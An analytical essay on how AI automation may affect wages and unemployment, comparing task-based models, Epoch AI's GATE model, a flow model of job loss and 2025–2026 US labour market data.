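Y = 1 / (b²/K + (1−b)²/L)

K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. A machine does as much as a person on any task it can do at all. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is (Y·(1−b)/L)². The table sets output per worker without machines at 1:

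| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker, 10 machines per worker | Wage, 10 machines per worker | Wage, 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 90% | 11 | 1.2 | 31 |
| 100% | 11 | 1 | 1 |

When machines have taken over half the tasks, wages have more than tripled. Machines make the automated half plentiful, and people put all their effort into the half that is still scarce. With ten machines per worker, wages peak when machines can do about 70% of tasks. Beyond that point wages fall, because so many people share so few tasks that human work is no longer scarce. With a hundred machines per worker, the peak comes at about 90%.

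Once machines can do everything, an extra worker adds only what an extra machine would, so no employer will pay a person more than it costs to use the machine. In this example, wages return to their starting level. Output never falls, but with ten machines per worker, labour's share of income drops from 100% to 9%.

Rising wages in the early years of automation are therefore weak evidence about what happens later. The same equation produces both the rise and the fall, and the turning point depends on how many tasks people will still do and how many machines there will be by then, neither of which anyone can observe in advance.

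### Small and large estimates for the coming years

Acemoglu's own forecast is one of the lowest. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He used exposure scores to estimate that about 20% of work is exposed to AI, and assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. Trials of AI tools suggested a 27% saving in labour costs on such tasks. Labour makes up about 53% of total costs, so the overall gain is 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.53, or 0.66%.

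Korinek and colleagues multiply the same kinds of quantities and get very different answers, because they consider larger values:

| | Share of work done with AI | Cost saving on that work | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario for 2030 | 4% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Substantial scenario for 2030 | 12% | 36% | 3.1% |
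| Extreme scenario for 2030 | 30% | 55% | 13% |

The disagreement is therefore more about AI and its adoption than about economics. Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply that companies used AI on about 1.4% of work in mid-2026, well below Acemoglu's 4.6%. But Acemoglu's figures for exposure and savings come from AI systems of 2023 and earlier, and AI has improved greatly since. His estimate of the economic effect is reasonable for those systems but probably too low for today's.

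A large gain in productivity need not mean large job losses. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares published forecasts, including a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 1.5% a year to growth, or about 16% over ten years. That is about 24 times Acemoglu's figure, yet Goldman Sachs expected AI to replace only 7% of American jobs, complement 63% and leave 30% unaffected.

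### If machines can do everything

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled the longer run in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They ranked tasks by complexity and assumed that machines take over increasingly complex ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human work has a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can start to fall earlier if automation outpaces the supply of machines, as in the example with ten machines per worker.

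According to Trammell and Korinek, the initial rise in wages in Korinek and Suh's results is robust, but the final level is not. Korinek and Suh fitted their equation to data from an economy that still needs people. A second version fits those data equally well but gives a different wage after full automation, so past data can't show whether that wage would be miserable or comfortable.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo considers what people would do after full automation. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy must do more of in order to grow, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. In his model, machines take over all the bottleneck work as compute expands, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages approach the value of the compute needed to replicate a person's work. Labour's share of income approaches zero, because compute keeps growing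 and the human workforce does not.

Wages could be a tiny share of an enormous economy and still provide a decent income. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall after full automation. They compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same skills as existing workers leave wages unchanged once there is enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, total pay for the existing population rises, although people in some occupations earn less.

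Competition for equipment could reverse this result. If robots become good enough, investors will build robots instead of the tools and buildings that make people productive. If equipment accounts for a third of the value of what people and equipment produce together, wages rise only when the productivity of human work grows more than half as fast as the efficiency of robots. If robots improved by 10% a year, the productivity of human work would have to grow by more than 5% a year.

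Scarce land and other natural resources could also hold wages down, because extra machines would compete with people for them. If these resources earn 5% of income and all technical progress improves machines, wages still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20. That condition rules out perfect substitutes, but it would hold if customers valued some services because a person provides them. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's suggestions of childcare, sport, the arts and religious services.

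None of this contradicts Acemoglu's forecast, which is about AI doing roughly 5% of work, while the other models are about what happens when it could do all of it. All of these models take the pace of automation as given. To estimate when AI will get from 5% to 100%, a modeller has to link automation to investment in AI.

### The GATE model

Epoch AI built GATE, short for "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous", to make this link. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with three parts:

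1. Spending on chips and research raises the stock of effective compute.
2. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks, and the rest of the compute runs "digital workers" that do them.
3. People, digital workers and ordinary capital produce the world's output, some of which goes back into chips and research.

A single imaginary planner decides each year how to split output between consumption and investment, and compute between training and running AI. It aims to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. By default it knows in advance how AI will develop, so investment rises sharply well before automation does.

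| Setting | Default value |
|---|---|
| Largest training run at the start of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Training needed to automate all tasks | about 3 × 10³⁶ operations |
| Tasks already automated | 10% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 |
| Compute to run one digital worker for a year | 10¹⁵ operations (easiest tasks) to 10²⁴ (hardest) |
| Compute available for running AI at the start | 10²⁸ operations a year |
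| Spending on new compute at the start | $200 billion a year |

The second row matters most. Getting from its first figure to its second takes almost eleven tenfold increases in effective training compute. The automated share stays at 10% for about the first five, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each further tenfold increase until AI can do everything. A company can also make up for a training shortfall of up to 300-fold by using more compute when it runs the model, so the first new automation comes sooner.

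To automate a task, AI must be both able to do it and cheap to run. The compute available at the start could run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest tasks, but only 10,000 on the hardest, even if AI could do them. The human labour force is 3.6 billion.

GATE uses versions of Jones's law for research on software and chips. The estimates it draws on for the returns to research effort, r, are about 1.25 for software and 5.2 for chips. GATE's defaults are about two-thirds lower, at 0.44 and 1.8, because doubling a research budget does not double the amount of research. With r at 0.44, software can't sustain an acceleration by itself in this model, and growth depends heavily on building more and better chips.

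The model has two ways of treating people whose tasks AI takes over. By default, it assumes they move immediately to other tasks. The alternative assumes they never do. The choice makes a large difference as long as there are tasks AI cannot do. With an unlimited supply of AI that can do half of all tasks, the economy's total labour input is at most 5.8 times what people alone provide if displaced workers move to other tasks, and 2.9 times if they do not.

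### What GATE predicts, and how far to trust it

Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) gives the model's prediction that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the model, the world automates most tasks within two decades, even with fairly low returns to research. During this automation, growth is 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were astonished that the default settings gave 23% growth in world output in 2027.

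GATE does not predict wages. Its planner assigns people to tasks directly, so the model has no labour market, and it also has no interest rates or other prices. Its equation for combining tasks resembles the one in the worked example, so adding competitive wages would probably produce a similar rise and fall. The paper leaves this for later work and notes that market prices would help people test the model earlier.

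With GATE's default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. Epoch AI itself calls this unrealistic. No such planner exists, and real investors do not know how AI will develop. They also have less reason to fund research because rivals share the benefits. GATE has optional settings for both problems, but even when the planner is uncertain, enough compute always automates everything in the model. GATE can therefore show how full automation might unfold, but not whether it will happen.

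GATE makes automation too easy by leaving out the robots AI would need for physical work and possible shortages of training data. It also makes growth too slow by leaving out AI's effect on research outside chips and software. People never gain new tasks in the model. The computation required for full automation is based on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 comparison with the brain, and the paper allows values from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations, a hundred-millionfold range.

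Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a strange result persists. A later article from Epoch AI mentions over forty parameters and optional settings that can make the simulation especially unstable.

Epoch AI has also run a version of GATE with uncertain investors, shared research benefits and workers who can't easily move. In an article on explosive growth, it reported that its work with GATE had made such growth seem possible in more scenarios than it had expected. It also acknowledged that a modeller who adds obstacles to make a model's results less extreme may simply be forcing it to give the desired answer. Epoch AI advises using GATE for the general pattern of events and not for precise numbers. This is sensible, but it means that GATE's 23% for 2027 is not evidence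 against Acemoglu's 0.66%.

### Full employment by assumption

We could learn little about unemployment from even a perfect version of these models, because most of them fix the number of workers and let wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear about this. In its model of European economies, "displacement" means that tasks move from people to machines while the number of people in work stays the same.

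The main scenario raises the share of tasks done by machines by 5 percentage points in the private sector and half as much in public services. Output grows by 12%. Wages rise if capital is freely available and fall if the capital stock is fixed, but nobody is out of work in either case. Government deficits in the European Union still rise by almost 1% of output, because governments there tax wages more heavily than profits. Any extra spending on unemployment benefits would add to these deficits.

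The assumption is reasonable for the distant future, because workers have eventually found other jobs after past waves of automation, but much less reasonable for a period of rapid change. If a machine can do a job for $5 an hour, a full-employment model predicts that the wage for that job will fall to $5. With a $15 minimum wage, the worker would lose the job instead. GATE's alternative setting, in which displaced people never work again, is no more useful for such a period, because it leaves out people who look for work and find it.

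### A simple model of unemployment

To forecast unemployment, a modeller has to track how many people lose jobs and how quickly they find new ones. Let s be the share of workers who lose their jobs each month and f the share of unemployed people who find one. The unemployment rate, u, stops changing when the two flows are equal:

s × (1 − u) = f × u, so u = s / (s + f)

The following values are illustrative:

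| Workers who lose jobs each month | Unemployed people who find jobs each month | Unemployment rate settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 28% | 4.1% |
| 1.7% | 28% | 5.7% |
| 1.2% | 20% | 5.7% |
| 1.7% | 20% | 7.8% |

Unemployment rises as much in the third row as in the second, but with no extra layoffs. Companies can therefore raise unemployment by using AI to avoid hiring, as well as by using it to replace staff. A forecaster who counts only layoffs would miss this increase.

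The second row requires an extra 0.5% of workers to lose their jobs every month, or about 6% a year, year after year. After a single wave of layoffs, half of the extra unemployment would disappear within two months if 28% of unemployed people still found jobs each month. If every task in Acemoglu's forecast meant a lost job, 4.6% of jobs would disappear over ten years. This would add only 0.04 percentage points to the monthly rate of job loss and raise unemployment from 4.1% to 4.2%.

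Unemployment rises further if people who lose their jobs to AI have trouble finding another. Suppose the extra 0.5% who lose their jobs each month need to retrain, so that only 8% of them find work each month, while everyone else finds work at the usual rate. Their average search then lasts about a year instead of three and a half months, and unemployment settles at 9.5% instead of 5.7%. The official unemployment rate may understate the problem, because it generally leaves out people on full-time courses unless they are also looking for work.

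### Adding job search to a model of AI

In a paper that the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues combine these flows with the task model. They divide American workers into two groups. About 62% have "cognitive" jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices, where AI can take over tasks. The rest, such as electricians and care workers, have jobs that AI does not directly affect.

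As AI spreads, companies need fewer cognitive workers. If cognitive wages fell immediately, companies would keep everyone on at lower pay. But wages in the model close only half of the gap to that lower level each year, so companies lay people off. These people look for work both inside and outside the cognitive group, but they are much less likely to find it outside. In normal times, their search there is 17% as effective as that of someone who already belongs to the other group. Without AI, about 0.92% of workers in the model leave their jobs each month and 23% of unemployed people find one, which gives an unemployment rate of 3.8%. In the American data behind the model, 22% of unemployed people find a job each month.

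The three scenarios differ in how much work AI does and in other assumptions about the labor market. In the modest scenario, AI replaces people in half of its uses and helps them in the other half, and one new task appears for every two that AI takes over. In the extreme scenario, AI replaces people in 90% of its uses, no new tasks appear, and searching in the other group is only 4% as effective.

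| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

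In the substantial scenario, AI takes over 9% of the economy's tasks outright, but overall unemployment rises by less than one percentage point. New tasks replace a quarter of those lost, cognitive employment falls by only 3.9%, and jobs elsewhere grow by 4.6%. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over tasks faster than people can change occupations, and unemployment passes the peak of nearly 10% that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

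Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI, and the median answers gave results close to the substantial scenario. The median respondent thought that someone who lost a job to AI would need about eight months to find one in a new occupation. Opinions varied widely, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it.

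The high unemployment in the extreme scenario depends on inputs that nobody has measured. AI has not yet displaced enough people to show how easily they change occupations, so the 4% is an assumption. The speed of wage adjustment is also assumed, and slower adjustment would mean more unemployment. The model also has no feedback from layoffs to spending. In a recession, people who lose their jobs buy less, which leads to more layoffs, so unemployment could be higher than the model predicts.

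In the model, everyone who leaves a cognitive job passes through unemployment, whereas in the past many people have retired, left the labour force or chosen a different career at the start. If people did so again, unemployment would rise less, though the number of people in work might fall just as far. The model also leaves out progress in robotics, which is why wages for electricians and care workers rise so much in the extreme scenario. If robots could do those jobs too, displaced office workers would have far fewer jobs to move into. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason.

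## What labour market data show so far

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, so AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States so far. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). Several models of work fit both facts, and choosing between them requires more detailed data.

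### Low unemployment with hardly any hiring

In the flow model, unemployment rises when companies hire less, as long as the number of people who want work stays the same. But the US labour force, which includes everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). It now contains about 170 million people, so an unemployment rate of 4.0% means about 6.8 million are unemployed. If the labour force had not shrunk over the year and the additional million people were all unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6%.

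Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, attributes the fall in unemployment to retirement and to net migration, which economists estimate turned negative in 2025. A shrinking labour force needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. It used to take about 100,000 a month, but current estimates range from 77,000 (Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City) to slightly below zero (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas). Employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month from September to November, which is too few by the Kansas City estimate and more than enough by the Dallas estimate.

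People who can't get an office job may also take another kind of job, return to college or stop looking, and none of them counts as unemployed. AI could therefore be reducing hiring without raising the unemployment rate, but AI isn't needed to explain the November figures. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. First estimates of job growth are also unreliable. The government initially reported a gain of 60,000 jobs for September and later revised it to 3,000.

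### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). This is about 5,000 a month in an economy with almost 160 million jobs. In the flow model, job losses would raise unemployment from 4.1% to 5.7% only if an extra 0.5% of workers, or about 800,000 people, lost their jobs every month.

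The count of job cuts attributed to AI leaves out companies that freeze hiring or don't replace people who leave. It can also be too high, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Some companies cut staff to pay for investment in AI, which economists don't call displacement because no machine has taken over the workers' tasks.

Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI vary too much for changes in AI's abilities to explain them. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 such cuts announced in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, but a few large announcements, or a change in the reasons companies choose to give, could account for the fall.

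Goldman Sachs also estimated in June that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, including jobs that companies never filled. Over a year, that would raise the unemployment rate by less than 0.1 percentage points even if nobody affected found other work. The bank sees the effects mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a Goldman Sachs memo in October described the effects spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

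How much unemployment layoffs cause depends on how long people take to find new work. According to Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, the search takes about five weeks longer for workers aged 35 and over. Adding five weeks to the average search in the flow model lowers the chance of finding a job each month from 28% to 21%. This drop matters, but it is much smaller than in the earlier example of people who have to retrain, whose monthly chance is 8%.

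Workers report far more AI job losses than companies do. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, which would be almost five million people, more than twenty times Goldman Sachs's count. Another 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI. If both figures were accurate, new work would be appearing faster than in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, which assumes one new task for every two that AI takes over. But people often don't know why they lost a job, and when the true share is small, a few mistaken answers can double the estimate.

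AI has also created jobs through construction. Goldman Sachs estimates that employment in building work linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 more than the usual trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished. In the GATE model, investment in AI surges well before most automation, so we would expect a building boom with few job losses early on, but we would expect the same if investors were too optimistic.

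### Jobs that companies never created

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, tried to estimate the missing hiring by extending the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present and comparing it with the actual figure. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a trend of about 33.4 million jobs and an actual level of about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. The researchers concluded that companies had never hired these people, rather than laying them off. Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out people who choose another career from the start, so it can't fully represent such a shortfall.

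The size of the gap depends on the assumed trend. If the gap built up steadily from the end of 2019, an expected annual growth rate about 0.7 percentage points lower would remove it. The American labour force has stopped growing, so some slowdown was likely with or without AI. But a stagnant labour force can't easily explain why white-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

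Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are stronger rival explanations, and the researchers acknowledge both. Companies that hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 would hire fewer afterwards. *Are You Unhired or Unfired?* (Poleg, 2026) tests this by comparing staff numbers with revenue at nine large software companies. The companies had slightly more staff than usual for their revenue in 2022, but had offset this by the end of 2023. Two years later they employed about 185,000 fewer people than the earlier relationship between staff and revenue predicted, a shortfall of 16%. The boom therefore doesn't explain the whole gap at these companies, although price rises or a shift to more profitable products could also raise revenue without extra staff.

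Job advertisements provide some evidence that beginners have lost the most. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. The jobs may also be getting harder to enter. According to an analysis by the consultancy PwC, reported in Fortune (2026), employers increasingly expect senior skills for entry-level jobs that AI affects, a change that a count of advertisements would miss.

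### Unemployment among new graduates

New graduates should be among the first to suffer if companies hire fewer beginners. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the class of 2026 might face its highest unemployment rate in years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined this concern using the government's monthly household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Because this group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer, they compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years.

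Unemployment among young graduates did not jump, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. Including them raised the unemployment rate by almost two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but much weaker evidence that AI has had no effect. The survey includes fairly few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest change. It also counts a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café as employed. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign that unemployment rose more in occupations that people can do remotely. This could reflect AI, which also works through a computer, or changes in remote work itself.

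### Young workers in exposed occupations

Researchers need data on people's jobs to see whether graduates are moving out of certain occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare people of the same age in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) presents the results of that study's August 2026 revision.

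Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with employment of similar people in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and economists found no widespread job loss. Companies mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

A 19% gap can arise without any unemployment if young people move to less exposed occupations. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten move from the exposed group to the other. The groups then employ 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, but nobody is unemployed. The gap is therefore compatible with Fairlie and Wu's result. Even if the people did lose their jobs, national figures would hardly change. If 3 million young people would otherwise have worked in highly exposed occupations,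 a 19% shortfall would be 570,000 people, or 0.3% of the labour force.

The pattern is roughly what we would expect if AI were the cause. Employment fell most where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their work. Young people lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, the kind of material language models learn from. Experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on knowledge acquired through practice.

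High interest rates are the main rival explanation. A company that can't borrow cheaply may stop hiring in every department, and if such companies employ many people in exposed occupations, the effect could be mistaken for that of AI. To account for this, the 2025 version of the study compared workers within the same company, and it still found a 16% relative decline. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when the economists left out technology companies and computing jobs.

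But part of the evidence is weaker in the 2026 revision, where estimates that account for each company's overall hiring depend more on the exact method, although they still point the same way. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use. AI probably caused part of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much. Fairlie and Wu cite four recent studies, including this one, that found sizeable declines in exposed occupations, and four that found little effect or favoured other causes.

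Base pay has changed much less than employment. This fits the slow wage adjustment in Korinek and colleagues' model better than the immediate adjustment in full-employment models.

### Earlier studies that found little effect

Two well-known studies from 2025 found almost no effect on jobs. The Budget Lab at Yale measured how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its index is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. If 2 of every 100 workers moved from clerical work to nursing, and nothing else changed, the index would be 2%. By October 2025, the index had risen only about one percentage point more than it did over a similar period when companies were adopting the internet. Part of the change in the mix had begun before ChatGPT's release.

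This is evidence against the idea that AI was already transforming the labour market by 2025. But an index for the whole economy would barely change if the problem were confined to young people. It would also not show whether a company was employing fewer beginners and more experienced people in the same occupation.

In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who used AI chatbots with people who did not, before and after the chatbots arrived. They found that average effects on earnings or hours were very unlikely to exceed 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

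People who adopt a new tool may differ from those who don't, so Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with workers whose employers didn't. Their result is stronger evidence about cause than most exposure studies provide. It shows that, at least at first, companies did not use the time saved to cut existing staff's hours or pay. But a comparison between people who already have jobs can't show whether companies hired fewer beginners.

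Both studies also cover much weaker AI than companies have now. The Danish data end before AI agents could do much useful work. They therefore support low estimates such as Acemoglu's for the AI of that time, but are weak evidence about the next few years.

### Why steady totals do not rule out late displacement

Many models predict little unemployment at first and a great deal later. The flow model shows how hard it would be to recognise such a path at the start. Suppose AI takes the jobs of 0.1% of workers in 2026, beyond normal job losses, and these workers have an 8% chance of finding a new job each month. In one case the yearly share stays at 0.1%, and in the other it doubles each year. The table shows where unemployment would settle if each year's rate of job loss continued:

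| Year | Extra job losses stay constant | Extra job losses double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 2027 | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 2028 | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| 2029 | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| 2030 | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| 2031 | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| 2032 | 4.2% | 9.9% |

The two cases differ by 0.1 points in 2027, the smallest change the official rate can show. Retirement and migration could easily hide a difference of that size. By the time the paths are clearly different, job losses in the second case need to double only two or three more times to cause a crisis.

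Current data do not show that job losses will double every year. A model that predicts a late surge in job losses needs a reason for the delay, or its supporters can keep postponing the date. Companies may wait to cut jobs until AI is reliable enough to do a whole job, or until they have reorganised around it. About 25% of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, according to Lichtenberg, but many probably use it for only a few tasks.

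Another reason, Poleg suggests, is that companies often keep people whose work they no longer need. Managers may not notice, or may prefer to avoid layoffs while business is good. A recession then forces them to look for savings, and the effects of several years of automation appear within months. On this view, we can't use low unemployment during an expansion to judge how many jobs AI could already replace.

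Mertens and colleagues are more hopeful, and think the gradual improvement in AI's abilities in their data gives governments time to prepare. But gradual improvement can still cause sudden job losses if many employers wait for the same level of reliability before replacing workers, or cut staff in the same recession.

### Predictions with dates

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known dated prediction in May 2025, when he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. At a constant rate, about 12% of the remaining jobs would disappear every eleven months. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, the position of young people in highly exposed occupations worsened by just under 5% in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace, the gap would be about 34% by May 2030.

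The comparison is rough because the data cover only the most exposed occupations and measure employment relative to a comparison group, but it suggests that job losses would have to speed up considerably for the prediction to come true. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had recently moderated their predictions. Altman has said he expected AI to have displaced more people by now.

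The McKinsey Global Institute made a less dramatic forecast in September 2026. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers (range 6 million to 16 million) may have to change occupation over the next decade. They think that the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but that only about one in seven of these workers could change occupation with little or no retraining.

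If the 11 million moves are spread evenly over ten years, about 0.06% of workers move each month. In the flow model, that raises unemployment from 4.1% to 4.3% if these people find work at the usual rate, and to about 4.8% if they have an 8% chance of finding work each month. The forecast therefore implies high unemployment only if the moves happen in a short period or retraining takes much longer than a year.

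The share of workplaces using AI is 2.3 percentage points higher than employers predicted six months earlier. This is some evidence against models that assume very slow adoption, though it doesn't show how much work AI does in each workplace.

### Observations that would separate the models

Over the next few years, the ages of the people affected could help show whether AI is only reducing entry-level hiring or also replacing experienced staff. If companies only stop hiring beginners, the shortfall should move up the age range by about a year each year, as the people they did not hire get older, and would reach people in their late twenties by 2030. If AI becomes able to replace experienced staff, employment among 40-year-olds should start to fall before those people reach that age. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'It's not going away'* that Brynjolfsson is working with ADP on a live dashboard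 of entry-level employment, which should make it possible to follow the youngest group closely.

Other measures would help to distinguish the explanations:

| What to watch | If interest rates and past overhiring are the cause | If AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring | If AI displaces office workers generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level hiring in exposed occupations after borrowing gets cheaper | Recovers | Stays low | Stays low |
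| Layoffs in exposed occupations | Fall as the economy strengthens | Change little | Rise among all ages |
| Time laid-off office workers need to find a job | Shortens as hiring recovers | Lengthens mainly for beginners | Lengthens for all ages |

The first row may take a while to test. The Federal Reserve was expected in December 2026 to raise interest rates for the second time since September. If hiring in exposed occupations falls again in 2027, AI and interest rates will both be plausible causes. Comparisons within companies would then be more useful than national totals.

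Relative pay could show which of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios is happening before unemployment does. In their results for 2030, AI raises pay in jobs such as electrical work and care relative to cognitive jobs by 0.7% in the modest scenario, 6% in the substantial one and 51% in the extreme one. If pay for electricians and care workers has hardly risen relative to office pay by 2029, the extreme scenario will be very unlikely to happen by 2030. This test works only while robots can't do these jobs.

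The next recession will test Poleg's idea. Office employment normally falls in a downturn and recovers with the economy. If companies cut far more office jobs than in past recessions of similar depth, and output recovers without those jobs coming back, they had probably been employing many people whose work AI could already do.
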